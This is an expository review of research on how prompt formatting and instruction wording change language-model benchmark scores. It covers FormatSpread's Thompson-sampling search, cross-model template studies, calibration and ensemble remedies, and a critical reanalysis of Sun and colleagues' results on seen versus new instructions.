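The R1 and Qwen-Math templates differ in their instructions, role markers and layout, so a gap between their scores could come from any of these. Experiments that change only the formatting (punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the style of option labels) remove most of this ambiguity. The question and the instruction keep their meaning, so a careful human reader would give the same answer to every version. If the score still changes, either the model or the scoring rule is responding to formatting that is irrelevant to the question.

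In 2023, Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a program that generates many formats for one task and searches for those that produce the highest and lowest accuracy. Several later experiments reused its task collection or its list of format components.

### How FormatSpread generates formats

FormatSpread starts from a task's original format and uses the grammar of descriptors, separators, spacing and list numbering to generate equivalent ones. For example, option labels can be digits, letters or Roman numerals, with punctuation such as brackets or a full stop. Sclar and colleagues chose values typical of human-written prompts and checked that the grammar could reproduce the formatting of more than 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions.

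Equivalent formats must keep the same descriptor words and have the same parts in the same order, so the program can't drop "Answer", for example. Other rules keep the formats natural. If the original uses one separator throughout, the program must change every copy of it in the same way, and it can't put a line break after a descriptor if the fields share a line. When the program changes the labels from A and B to I and II, it makes the same change in the instruction and the solved examples so the prompt doesn't contradict itself.

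### Searching for the best and worst formats

FormatSpread estimates the range of a model's performance across a set of equivalent formats. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model runs for a single task. FormatSpread needs far fewer because it uses Thompson sampling, which divides a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality.

For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. This is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that work like counts of right and wrong answers. If the original format has accuracy $x$, every format starts with

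$$\alpha=\max\left(\frac{5x}{1-x},\,1.1\right),\qquad \beta=5$$

The mean of a Beta distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so the starting estimate for every format is $x$, except when $x$ is very low. Because $\beta$ is small, a few dozen results can outweigh that estimate.

Suppose the original format scores 60%. Then $\alpha$ is 7.5, and every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5). After two batches of 20 items, three invented formats might look like this:

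| Format | Right so far | Distribution | Mean | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 of 20 | Beta(21.5, 11) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Q | 8 of 20 | Beta(15.5, 17) | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| R | untested | Beta(7.5, 5) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

In each round, the program draws one random value from every distribution and tests the format with the highest draw. Here it picks R, although P has the higher mean, because R's distribution is still wide. If the model gets 17 of the next 20 items right with R, R's distribution becomes Beta(24.5, 8), with a mean of 0.75, and R will often have the highest draw in later rounds. Q seldom will, so the program uses few runs on it.

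The program uses half its runs to find the best format and the other half to find the worst. In the second search, it keeps the counts from the first and tests the format with the lowest draw. With 320 formats and 51,200 runs (an average of 160 per format), this method's estimate came within one percentage point of the true range. Splitting the runs equally came within four points, and another search method, Upper Confidence Bound, came within eleven.

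### Ranges in the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with one or five solved examples in the prompt, keeping the examples and their order fixed. With ten random formats per task, the median range between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. In a fifth of the tasks, the range was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Ten formats understate the full range, since going from ten to twenty would widen it by five points or more in about 17% of tasks. However, the study used option ranking by default to score answers, a method that Hua and colleagues later argued inflates such ranges.

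For two models that were expensive to run, they searched 320 formats with one solved example and 40,000 runs per task. All figures except the scoring rule are in percentage points:

| | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Option ranking | Start of the reply compared with the key |
| Median range | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean range | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Range in the top quarter of tasks | 29.2 or more | 14.8 or more |
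| Largest range | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The columns are not directly comparable. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities that option ranking needs, so GPT-3.5 was scored by comparing the start of its reply with the key. On the smaller open models, this method gave wider ranges than option ranking, with medians from 12 to 28 points. Scoring both models the same way would therefore probably have made GPT-3.5 look even steadier by comparison.

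One of the largest effects of a single edit appeared in a task where the model reads a short passage and classifies the stereotype in it as gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among the four categories would give about 25%, so it can't explain the lower score. A model could score that low by choosing one rare category for nearly every passage.

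The colon's effect depends on how replies are scored. When Sclar and colleagues compared the start of each reply with the answer key, the order reversed, and the format with colons got 61.2% against 33.2% without them. A generated reply can also fail by naming none of the four categories. Accuracy correlated with the share of replies that matched any valid option, at 0.93 to 0.96 for the Falcon models and 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models. Under this scoring rule, much of the accuracy lost to a bad format therefore comes from replies that match no valid option.

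Performance varied considerably across formats for both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct, so tuning did not remove the sensitivity. One pair of small models is too little evidence to tell whether tuning usually reduces it. Tuning did change which formats worked well. When one format was worse than another for the base model, it was also worse for the tuned model in 61.1% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if there were no relation.

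Changing the format can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model beats another by at least two points when both use the same format. Sclar and colleagues calculated the probability that the other model would win by at least two points if both switched to a different format. It was 14.1% for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B and 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so an evaluator who used only one format could have reported either model as significantly better.

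### Why single edits are hard to predict

Sclar and colleagues found no evidence that an evaluator can find a good format by making one edit at a time and keeping the improvements, which would work if quality varied smoothly across formats. They looked at chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose steadily or fell steadily in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Random ordering would give 33.3%, since accuracy rises or falls steadily in two of the six possible orders. Noise may explain part of this result, because each accuracy came from 250 items and about three-quarters of single edits changed the score by less than five points. The result is the reason FormatSpread samples from the whole set of formats.

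Some formatting components affect accuracy more than others. In tests of 500 formats on 31 tasks, at least two separators gave clearly different distributions of accuracy in 22% of tasks. The figure was 10% for numbering style and zero for capitalization. No style of capitals was reliably better when the other components also varied, but capitalization can still change a particular format's score. In one task, switching "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

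The type of model may also affect which formatting edits matter most. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares adding symbols, such as changing a colon to a double colon, with changing capitalization. Nine of ten dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were more sensitive to added symbols. Five of six mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive to changed capitalization. The paper measures sensitivity through interactions between parts of the prompt, not through accuracy, so these results don't show how much an edit would lower a model's score.

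Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a prompt's format could be identified from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state. They recorded the model's last hidden layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, just before it produced its first token. They reduced each list to its 100 most informative dimensions and trained a classifier to tell which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on each of 31 tasks. This is not very surprising, since a model has to keep track of the layout to continue the text. When the classifier had only two dimensions, its accuracy on a task correlated moderately with the task's range (0.42 with one solved example and 0.56 with five). Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart internally therefore tended to have larger ranges, but the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

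### How often people meet the bad formats

FormatSpread holds the meaning fixed, so differences in question difficulty can't explain an 80-point range. This is the design's main advantage over paraphrasing.

The design can't show how often the worst formats appear in benchmarks or everyday use. FormatSpread samples formats at random from its grammar without weighting them by how common they are, so it can include formats few people would write, such as a double colon with no space after it. Extreme scores may also be uncommon. Across 500 formats, the median standard deviation was about 4 points, so in a typical task most formats would score within several points of the average. Someone who picks a format at random is unlikely to get the worst one, and someone who tries a few on sample questions would probably notice a terrible one. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing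 models report a range, but they accept that people building a product can choose a single format that works well enough.

But the grammar also leaves out much of what real users do, such as misspelling words, pasting in broken tables or omitting the instruction. A model whose performance varies little across tidy formats could still vary widely on prompts like these.

### Good formats for one model may be poor for another

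In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested on 21 models and four text classification datasets whether the best template could be found once and used everywhere. They built each template from four parts: a phrase around the input, a phrase around the answer, a separator within each solved example, and a separator between examples. The answer phrase could be "sentiment: positive" or "It was positive", so the experiment changed some wording as well as the formatting.

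One study tested 19 base models on 30 templates and compared the ten best templates for each pair of models. It measured overlap as the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two models that share seven of their top ten have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54. Two random lists would share about three, for an overlap of about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models exceeded 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates, and low overlaps were common even within a family of models trained on the same data.

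Even when the overlap is low, one model's best template does not necessarily perform badly on another. Voronov and colleagues chose the top ten because the tenth-best template still achieved about 90% of the best score on average. But the drop in score can be large, and comparing models on a template tuned on one of them favors that model. The best templates also changed with the number of solved examples and the method of turning probabilities into an answer, so an evaluator would have to repeat the search for every combination.

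He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made larger changes to the layout. They wrote each prompt as plain text, in Markdown (with headings and bullet points), and in YAML and JSON, two notations that programs use for structured data. The content was meant to be the same in all four, though the prompts they print for one task also differ slightly in wording. These are accuracies in percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

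| Layout | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5 | 81.0 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.3 |
| YAML | 56.4 | 80.8 |
| JSON | 59.7 | 73.9 |

JSON was the best layout for GPT-3.5 and the worst for GPT-4 Turbo. The gap between the best and worst layouts was 9.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 7.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo, the newer model. Without JSON, GPT-4 Turbo's gap was half a point.

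He and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16% of MMLU questions when the layout changed from Markdown to JSON. This figure probably counts replies with different text as different even when they choose the same option. The model is very unlikely to have chosen the same option on only 16% of questions, because its accuracies under the two layouts were 50.0% and 59.7%. It must therefore have been right under both layouts on at least 9.7% of questions, and on about 30% if its successes were independent.

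The most striking result was on the HumanEval programming benchmark, where an older version of GPT-4 scored 76.2% with plain-text prompts and 21.95% with JSON prompts. He and colleagues read the outputs and found that with JSON, the model usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing the program. The other models didn't do this. The failure matters to anyone who needs the code, but the low score is weak evidence about whether the model could have written it.

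*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports similar failures. It tests four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, using five families of wrappers (text around the question that sets the form of the answer). It pads the prompts to a fixed number of characters, so that length is less likely to explain the differences. Across 140,000 replies, much of the difference in accuracy between wrappers depended on whether a program could extract an answer from the reply. The size of the effect also varied sharply between models.

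### Remedies and newer models

The models in FormatSpread's experiments are now several generations old. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of the design with eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used 52 tasks from the same collection, with ten formats per task and two solved examples, and compared several ways of making scores less dependent on format.

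Batch calibration worked best. It assumes that a format can make one answer more probable for every item, whatever the question. The method estimates this bias by averaging each answer's log-probability over a batch of $B$ items, then subtracts it:

$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_y\left[\log p(y\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log p(y\mid x_j)\right]$$

Suppose that under some format "yes" averages −0.4 and "no" averages −1.4. For one item the model gives "yes" −0.6 and "no" −1.2, so its uncorrected answer is "yes". Subtracting the averages leaves −0.2 for "yes" and +0.2 for "no", so the answer becomes "no". The format's general preference for "yes" had hidden the fact that "no" was more likely than usual for this item.

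Batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly narrowed the range of accuracy across formats on six. But it pushes predictions towards using every answer equally often. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the test sets so that one answer was correct for 90% of items, batch calibration lost more accuracy than any other method and did worse than ordinary prompting.

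Voronov and colleagues proposed another remedy, the template ensemble, which runs the model on several templates and averages the probabilities it gives each answer. On film reviews with two solved examples, using five templates raised Falcon-40B's mean accuracy from 79% to 93% and cut the standard deviation from 17 points to 1, though the 17 points also include variation from the choice of solved examples. The gains were smaller elsewhere. When LLaMA-2-70B sorted questions by type, its mean accuracy rose only from 41% to 42%, and the standard deviation didn't fall. In the later comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, ensembles significantly narrowed the range on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad format could spoil the average. Ensembles also multiply the computation by the number of templates.

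Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples in many formats using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose well above that of ordinary prompting, but the range across formats narrowed significantly on only one model and widened on another. When the training data came from a different source than the test tasks, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. The training was light and the dataset small, so these results don't rule out a benefit from including many formats in full instruction tuning.

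They also compared option ranking with having the same eight models generate text, which a program then checked against the answer key. Results varied more across formats with generated text for all eight models. Gemma 2 9B had a standard deviation of about 16 points with generated text and 1.5 with option ranking, while Llama 3.1 8B had 5.5 and 3.

To see whether the problem remained in much stronger models, Seleznyov and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were frontier models at the time, on ten of the tasks:

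| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average range (points) | Average range with voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The larger models' scores varied much less across formats, though single tasks still had ranges of 8 to 10 points. The researchers attribute this to scale, but these models also differ from the small ones in their training. On average, DeepSeek leads GPT-4.1 by almost 12 points, far more than either model's range, so a different format would be unlikely to reverse their order. It could more easily reverse a lead of two or three points.

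The last column shows an ensemble that takes a majority vote over the answers, which doesn't require the model's probabilities. A bad format gets only one vote, however extreme its probabilities. Voting narrowed the range in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task and left accuracy almost unchanged. Voronov and colleagues had rejected voting because it did badly on tasks with many possible answers, whereas these tasks had at most four.

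### The same problem as a spreadsheet and as a memory test

Small models can still fail completely when the form of a problem changes. AI2's StateBench, introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), tests whether a model can follow a series of changes to a set of variables and choose the correct final values from five options. Each problem comes in six versions with the same logical structure, including code, cubes to paint, people moving between rooms and entries in a spreadsheet. Another version imitates RULER, a test of memory for long texts, and hides "special magic numbers" in unrelated prose.

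At the easiest level, no variable changes from its first value, so the model only has to recall what it read. Small models scored nearly perfectly on these problems in the RULER version and near chance in the spreadsheet version. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled long problems better in the RULER version. At the hardest level, every pretrained model scored at chance even in its best format, so a small range across formats there would be another floor effect, like GPT-3's on RTE.

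These versions require the same calculation but differ in vocabulary and sentence structure, so StateBench isn't a pure test of formatting in FormatSpread's sense. For example, one version assigns a value with "Enter 8 in cell A1", while another uses a sentence about magic numbers. The paper's main chart for pretrained models shows each model's score in its best format. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can do the task at all, but it overstates how well the model would do in a format someone else had chosen.

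Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes research notes, repeated part of the comparison with three small public models on 76 of the easiest problems. The accuracies are in percent, and guessing would give 20%:

| Model | RULER version | Computer code | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 85 | 76 | 25 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 97 | 93 | 42 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 100 | 100 | 88 |

The smallest model solved 47 problems in the RULER version that it failed as spreadsheets, while the reverse happened with only one. Prompt length doesn't explain this, since the RULER prompts were typically almost twice as long. Foma suggests that the RULER sentences are closer to the text the models learned from. This fits the results, but the rerun didn't cover the training data.

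Training on some formats doesn't necessarily help with another. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a small component that learns to pick out the changes in a StateBench problem while the attached language model stays fixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model and training data that included both the code and spreadsheet versions, the system found the exact final values in 1,151 of 1,152 test problems. In a separate test with a much smaller model, the component was trained on two other versions and then tested on the spreadsheet version. It found none of the exact final values, and its multiple-choice accuracy was at chance.

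## Tests with instructions written after training

FormatSpread keeps the meaning of a prompt fixed, but it can't show whether a particular format was in a model's training data. A format that lowers the score may be difficult for any model, or only unfamiliar to that one. To tell which, an evaluator needs models with published training templates and new templates that people wrote after training. Sun and colleagues assembled both in 2023. Their tuned models did worse on average with the new wording, but the loss was smaller than the paper's text states, and much of it came from a few datasets.

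### Old and new instructions for the same questions

Sun and colleagues tested five models from three families. Flan-T5 (3 and 11 billion parameters) is Google's T5 tuned on a larger successor to FLAN's training collection. T0++ (11 billion) is a version of T0 trained on more datasets. Alpaca (7 and 13 billion) is Meta's LLaMA tuned on about 52,000 instructions.

The seen instructions were general wordings for asking multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, or for sorting texts into categories. Of these, 103 came from Flan's training collection, 51 from Alpaca's and 28 from T0's. Each model received only the instructions from its own family's collection.

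Thirty-six graduate students volunteered about half an hour each to write the new instructions. They saw a description and an example of each task, and wrote the instruction they thought would work best on tuned models such as Flan-T5. The main comparison uses 160 of the resulting 319 instructions: 20 for MMLU and ten for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small subset of BIG-bench's 204 varied tasks.

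The revised version of the paper opens with an example in which a model must say what liquids in a desert will be. The model chooses "meager" when given a familiar instruction to pick the correct option, but "rainbow" when given a new instruction describing the question as one that requires expert knowledge.

### How large the drop is

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when new instructions replaced seen ones. The last column gives the average standard deviation across seen instructions, then across new ones.

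| Model | MMLU | Question answering (8 tasks) | Yes-or-no (4) | Multi-class (2) | Overall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 | 1.7 → 5.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 | 2.1 → 5.2 |
| T0++ | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 | 2.3 → 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 | 2.3 → 4.7 |
| Alpaca-13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 | 2.3 → 4.9 |

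(The paper prints 14.0 as the last standard deviation for Alpaca-13B, apparently by mistake. The mean of the model's four columns is 4.9.)

In Sun and colleagues' table, every model did worse overall with new instructions, by 2.2 to 5.6 points, with a mean drop of 3.8. They write in the text that the drop averages more than five points and that Flan-T5-11B loses 6.9. Both claims still appear beside the same table in the revised version they submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The appendix's scores for single datasets support the table, so this report uses the table's figures.

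In that version, Sun and colleagues ran a paired t-test across datasets and report statistically significant drops for every model except T0++. The same test on the 15 dataset averages in the appendix gives a p-value of about 0.02 for Flan-T5-3B but about 0.11 for the other three models, so the published result may depend on counting MMLU's 57 subjects separately.

The overall figure is a plain average of the four columns, so the two multi-class tasks count as much as all of MMLU. In one of them, Vitamin C, the model judges whether a passage makes a claim true, false or neither. Alpaca-7B fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on it, and Alpaca-13B from 54.9% to 23.6%. On the other task, identifying a language, both models did slightly better with the new instructions. Without Vitamin C, the overall drop would be 1.3 points for Alpaca-7B and 0.9 for Alpaca-13B.

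T0++ has a similar outlier in Winowhy, where the model judges whether a reason explains what a pronoun refers to. T0++ scored 99.6% with seen instructions and 60.9% with new ones. The 99.6% is suspicious, because T0++ scored close to 50% on two of the other three yes-or-no tasks. Without Winowhy, its overall drop shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.5. The two Flan-T5 models lost about 16 points on this task, and without it their overall drops would be 2.2 and 1.0. Leaving out the worst dataset would shrink any overall drop, but one that depends this much on single datasets is a poor guide to the drop on another benchmark.

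New instructions increase the spread of scores more consistently than they lower the average. On a task that involved describing lines of code, Flan-T5-11B averaged 83.6% with instructions seen in training and 72.9% with the ten new ones. The standard deviation rose from 1.7 points to 22.2, so some of the new instructions must have worked very badly while others worked well.

### Whether unfamiliar wording caused it

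Besides being new to the model, the students' instructions were written for a particular task, while the seen ones were generic. Students could also decide whether the model should answer with a letter or the full text of an option, and could leave out information they found distracting. Their templates therefore varied in layout and answer format as well as wording.

The seen instructions, by contrast, include near copies of one another. The first three question-answering templates from Flan's collection contain the same paragraph, with small additions such as "Definition:" before it or "Output:" at the end. Scores on near copies will be close together whether or not a model has trained on them, so comparing standard deviations overstates the effect of unfamiliar wording.

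The comparison is fairer on MMLU because the students wrote generic instructions there too. On this benchmark, the drop nearly disappears for every model except Alpaca-7B. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the new instructions being similar to the seen ones. It may also be that task-specific instructions lowered performance on BIG-bench Lite, whether or not the model had seen them.

An untuned model would have been a useful control. With $S$ for the seen set and $N$ for the new one, the part of the drop due to training on $S$ is roughly

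$$\big[A(\text{tuned},S)-A(\text{tuned},N)\big]-\big[A(\text{base},S)-A(\text{base},N)\big]$$

Suppose a tuned model falls from 60% to 55% on the new instructions, and its base model falls from 45% to 42%. Three of the tuned model's five lost points would reflect instructions that work less well for both models, and only two would come from training. The main comparison includes no base models, and on many of these tasks a base model might score too close to chance to be informative.

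All five models received the same new instructions for Vitamin C, which makes it a partial control. Flan-T5 and T0++ scored as well with the new instructions as with seen ones, or slightly better, so the instructions were usable and the problem was specific to Alpaca. Alpaca-7B scored 18.1%, whereas guessing among the three answers would give about 33%, so it must have systematically preferred wrong answers.

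Sun and colleagues scored answers by option ranking, which could produce such a result because a new instruction can make one answer word more probable for every passage. Batch calibration corrects this kind of bias. Sun and colleagues write that option ranking usually gives the same accuracy as exact matching, but they print no comparison, so Hua and colleagues' objection to such scoring applies here too.

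The revised paper also includes tasks where the model writes text, and the measured effect of new instructions on these tasks depends heavily on the metric. When Flan-T5-3B summarized news articles from the CNN/DM dataset, new instructions lowered its ROUGE-2 score from 41.5 to 32.3. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference summary. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, stayed at 95.3. BERTScore hardly varies between any of the models, so it may be too insensitive to detect a real loss. But the new instructions may have changed the style or length of the summaries without making them worse.

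### Wrong instructions from training

The paper's most quoted result comes from a smaller experiment with Flan-T5-11B on seven BIG-bench datasets. Sun and colleagues compared six kinds of instruction. For identifying a language, for example, an unsuitable instruction from training asks for the category to which four words belong. The revised version repeats the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model. All scores are in percent:

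| Instruction | Flan-T5-11B | Flan-T5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| From the most similar training task | 60.5 | 58.1 |
| From an unsuitable training task | 57.4 | 52.2 |
| New, by the students | 56.8 | 55.3 |
| New, by the task's designer | 56.4 | 44.2 |
| Nonsense | 39.3 | 30.6 |
| From the most similar training task, negated | 30.0 | 48.3 |

On the 11B model, wrong instructions seen in training scored higher on average than correct new ones. Sun and colleagues call this striking and infer that such models may rely too much on having seen an instruction before. But the wrong instructions led the students' instructions by only 0.6 points and scored higher on just four of the seven datasets. They led the designers' instructions by one point, entirely because of one dataset, where they scored 78.9% against 58.3%. On the 3B model, the students' instructions scored three points higher than the wrong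 ones.

The wrong instructions were only partly wrong, because they came from tasks with the same form of answer. The model also still received the item and ranked the same options, and it could often work out the task from the item and options alone. This suggests that a precise description of the task adds little. But the instruction did matter, since replacing it with nonsense lowered the 11B model's score by about 20 points.

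Adding "not" to the instructions cut the 11B model's average score from 60.5% to 30.0%, which is further evidence that the model responded to what the instructions meant. A model that obeys an instruction to choose the language in which a text is *not* written should get a low score. However, adding "not" made almost no difference on two datasets, including language identification, and the 3B model's average fell by only ten points.

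### Larger models

Sun and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the revised version of the paper adds Flan-UL2, a related model with 20 billion. The gap between seen and new instructions showed no clear trend with model size. On question answering, it was 3.1 points at 770 million parameters, 3.0 at 3 billion, and 3.4 at both 11 and 20 billion. The smallest models score near chance on many tasks, so their gaps are small partly because their scores have little room to fall.

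Model size explained only 0.2% of the variation in the gap across datasets. Sun and colleagues interpret the regression as showing a very slight improvement with size, but the slope they report is positive, which would mean a slightly larger gap in larger models. These results provide little evidence about models with far more than 20 billion parameters, and none about newer training methods.

Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, found that unfamiliar wording hurt larger models more. They took FLAN's templates and added a phrase that should change nothing, such as "without generating unrelated text". They made 80 versions by combining ten synonyms for "unrelated" with eight nouns that are prominent in FLAN's templates, including "questions", "answers" and "summaries". They tested three models on MMLU and on BBH, a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks, with these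 accuracies in percent:

| Model | MMLU, standard | MMLU, phrase added | BBH, standard | BBH, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 47.1 | 46.3 | 33.7 | 27.3 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 52.5 | 46.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 53.1 | 37.1 | 34.5 | 16.7 |

The effect depended on the noun at the end of the phrase. Flan-UL2 lost 35.1 points on MMLU when the noun was "questions" and 1.2 when it was "answers". Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the models overfitted to words that signal a particular task in the training templates.

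However, they scored replies by exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong form counted as an error. On a yes-or-no task about sports, Flan-T5-11B often replied with an option label such as "(II)" under the standard instruction. The added phrase made it reply "yes" or "no" more often and raised its score to about 40%. At least some of the losses elsewhere could have come from replies shifting away from the required form.

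The results for Flan-UL2 on MMLU support this reading. The model lost 16 points with the added phrase when scored by exact match, but 0.2 points with Sun and colleagues' new instructions when scored by option ranking. The two tests differ in wording as well as scoring, so the comparison is not controlled. But a model can still rank the right option first under unfamiliar wording and fail badly at writing it in the required form.

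### Solved examples in the prompt

Solved examples usually reduce the effect of new wording, but they make the score depend on which examples are used. On MMLU, one example cut the gap between seen and new instructions from 0.6 points to 0.2 for Flan-T5-3B and from 2.2 to 1.1 for Alpaca-7B. Three examples did no better than one. The standard deviation of Alpaca-7B's scores rose from 1.4 points without examples to 3.9 with three, and to 5.8 when Sun and colleagues repeated the three-example test with other randomly chosen examples.

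Adding an example to the prompt doesn't always narrow the gap. On a BIG-bench task that tests whether a model recognizes questions with no known answer, Flan-T5-11B's gap grew from 4.1 points without an example to 8.7 with one.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, had found a stronger protective effect. They used T5 models tuned on 1,462 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where a paragraph defines each task. On held-out tasks, they damaged the definitions by deleting, replacing or shuffling words. These are the 3-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent, on textual entailment, another name for natural language inference:

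| Definition | Without examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 | 46.6 |
| Common words deleted | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| Words shuffled | 8.6 | 41.5 |
| Another task's definition | 1.2 | 28.3 |

When the prompt included examples, a garbled definition had little effect on the model's performance. Across task types, a wrong definition with correct examples usually worked better than the correct definition alone.

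They then tested proper paraphrases. Three graduate students each rewrote the definitions of 23 held-out tasks, and two other people checked that every new version was valid and different enough. With examples in the prompt, average scores fell by only 0.6 points for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 11B model. These averages mix exact-match accuracy with an overlap score, depending on the task. The 3B model's changes ranged from a fall of 5.4 points on classifying remarks in a dialogue to a rise of 7.9 on textual entailment.

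This small effect does not contradict the larger one in Sun and colleagues' experiment. All 23 tasks were held out of training, so the original definitions were also unseen and shared only a house style with the training definitions. Gu, Zhao and colleagues also never tested the paraphrases without examples, the condition in which Sun and colleagues found most of their drop. Gu, Zhao and colleagues' evidence that tuned models are fragile without examples comes from damaged definitions and from a different dataset.

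### When the task is new as well

That dataset, DiversePrompt, has 24 tasks with short prompts, averaging about 11 words. The tuned models did badly on it. Even the 11B model scored 11.4% on sums and 49.0% on judging sentiment. Gu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the short prompts were too unlike the long definitions used in training. They also acknowledge that many of the tasks were unlike the training tasks, and the prompts included no examples. Because these differences occurred together, the effect of the unfamiliar wording can't be separated from the others.

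Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, tried to remove one source of confusion by giving six tuned models the same input sentences in two forms. One form was relation extraction, which was new to the models. It asks how two entities in a sentence are related, for example whether a person works for an organization, and the options were labels such as "per:employee_of". The other form was a multiple-choice question, a familiar type of task, and the options were full sentences, such as one stating that the person is an employee of the organization.

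The models scored lower on relation extraction in 18 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Scores fell by an average of about 6 points on F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true relations it finds. The results varied widely. Flan-T5-11B lost 17.0 points on one dataset and 0.2 on another, while T0++ gained 15.0 on a third. Three of the four datasets are versions of the same collection, so the four provide less independent evidence than four unrelated datasets would.

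Keeping the sentence fixed did not isolate the effect of the template. Ni and colleagues wrote new wordings for both forms, so "seen" in their study refers to the type of task. Full sentences may also be easier to judge than coded labels, even for a model that has trained on neither. An earlier team had designed the question form because it improved performance. The familiar task in the experiment therefore also had the more convenient form.

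The standard deviation of Flan-T5-11B's scores across four wordings was at most 1.3 points for the question form and between 2.4 and 3.8 points for relation extraction. Both sets contain new wordings, so the near copies that complicated Sun and colleagues' comparison are not a problem here.

### Internal distance and a learned prefix

If unfamiliarity causes the drop, instructions that differ more from the training ones should lower performance more. To measure the difference, Sun and colleagues recorded the state of the model's second-to-last layer as it produced the first token of its answer. They then calculated the distance from each new instruction to the nearest training instruction. In Flan-T5-11B, performance dropped by 0.5 points on MMLU (average distance 19.8), 2.0 on yes-or-no tasks (25.3), 2.8 on multi-class tasks (26.1) and 3.4 on question answering (37.9).

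The order matches what the explanation predicts, but there are only four groups. A regression on finer-grained data found a weak relationship (p = 0.08). The distance may also reflect a change in the expected answer, such as from a letter to a word, which could itself lower the score.

They then tried to reduce the distance through training. They left the model's weights alone and added a learned prefix, ten artificial tokens placed before the prompt, often called a soft prompt. GPT-4 paraphrased about 1,000 instructions from each training collection, and the prefix learned to minimize

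$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq r}\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_i^{(j)}\,\|\,\hat y_r^{(j)}\big)$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second measures how far the model's predictions under each paraphrase $i$ differ from those under the original instruction $r$, at each token position $j$, for $N$ versions of an instruction. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $\lambda=0.8$, most of the weight was on consistency. The accuracies before and after, in percent, were:

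| Model and benchmark | Seen instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B, MMLU | 48.1 → 48.1 | 47.5 → 47.9 |
| Flan-T5-3B, BIG-bench Lite | 56.1 → 55.9 | 51.9 → 53.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, MMLU | 41.9 → 42.4 | 39.7 → 41.8 |
| Alpaca-7B, BIG-bench Lite | 47.6 → 47.9 | 42.9 → 46.6 |

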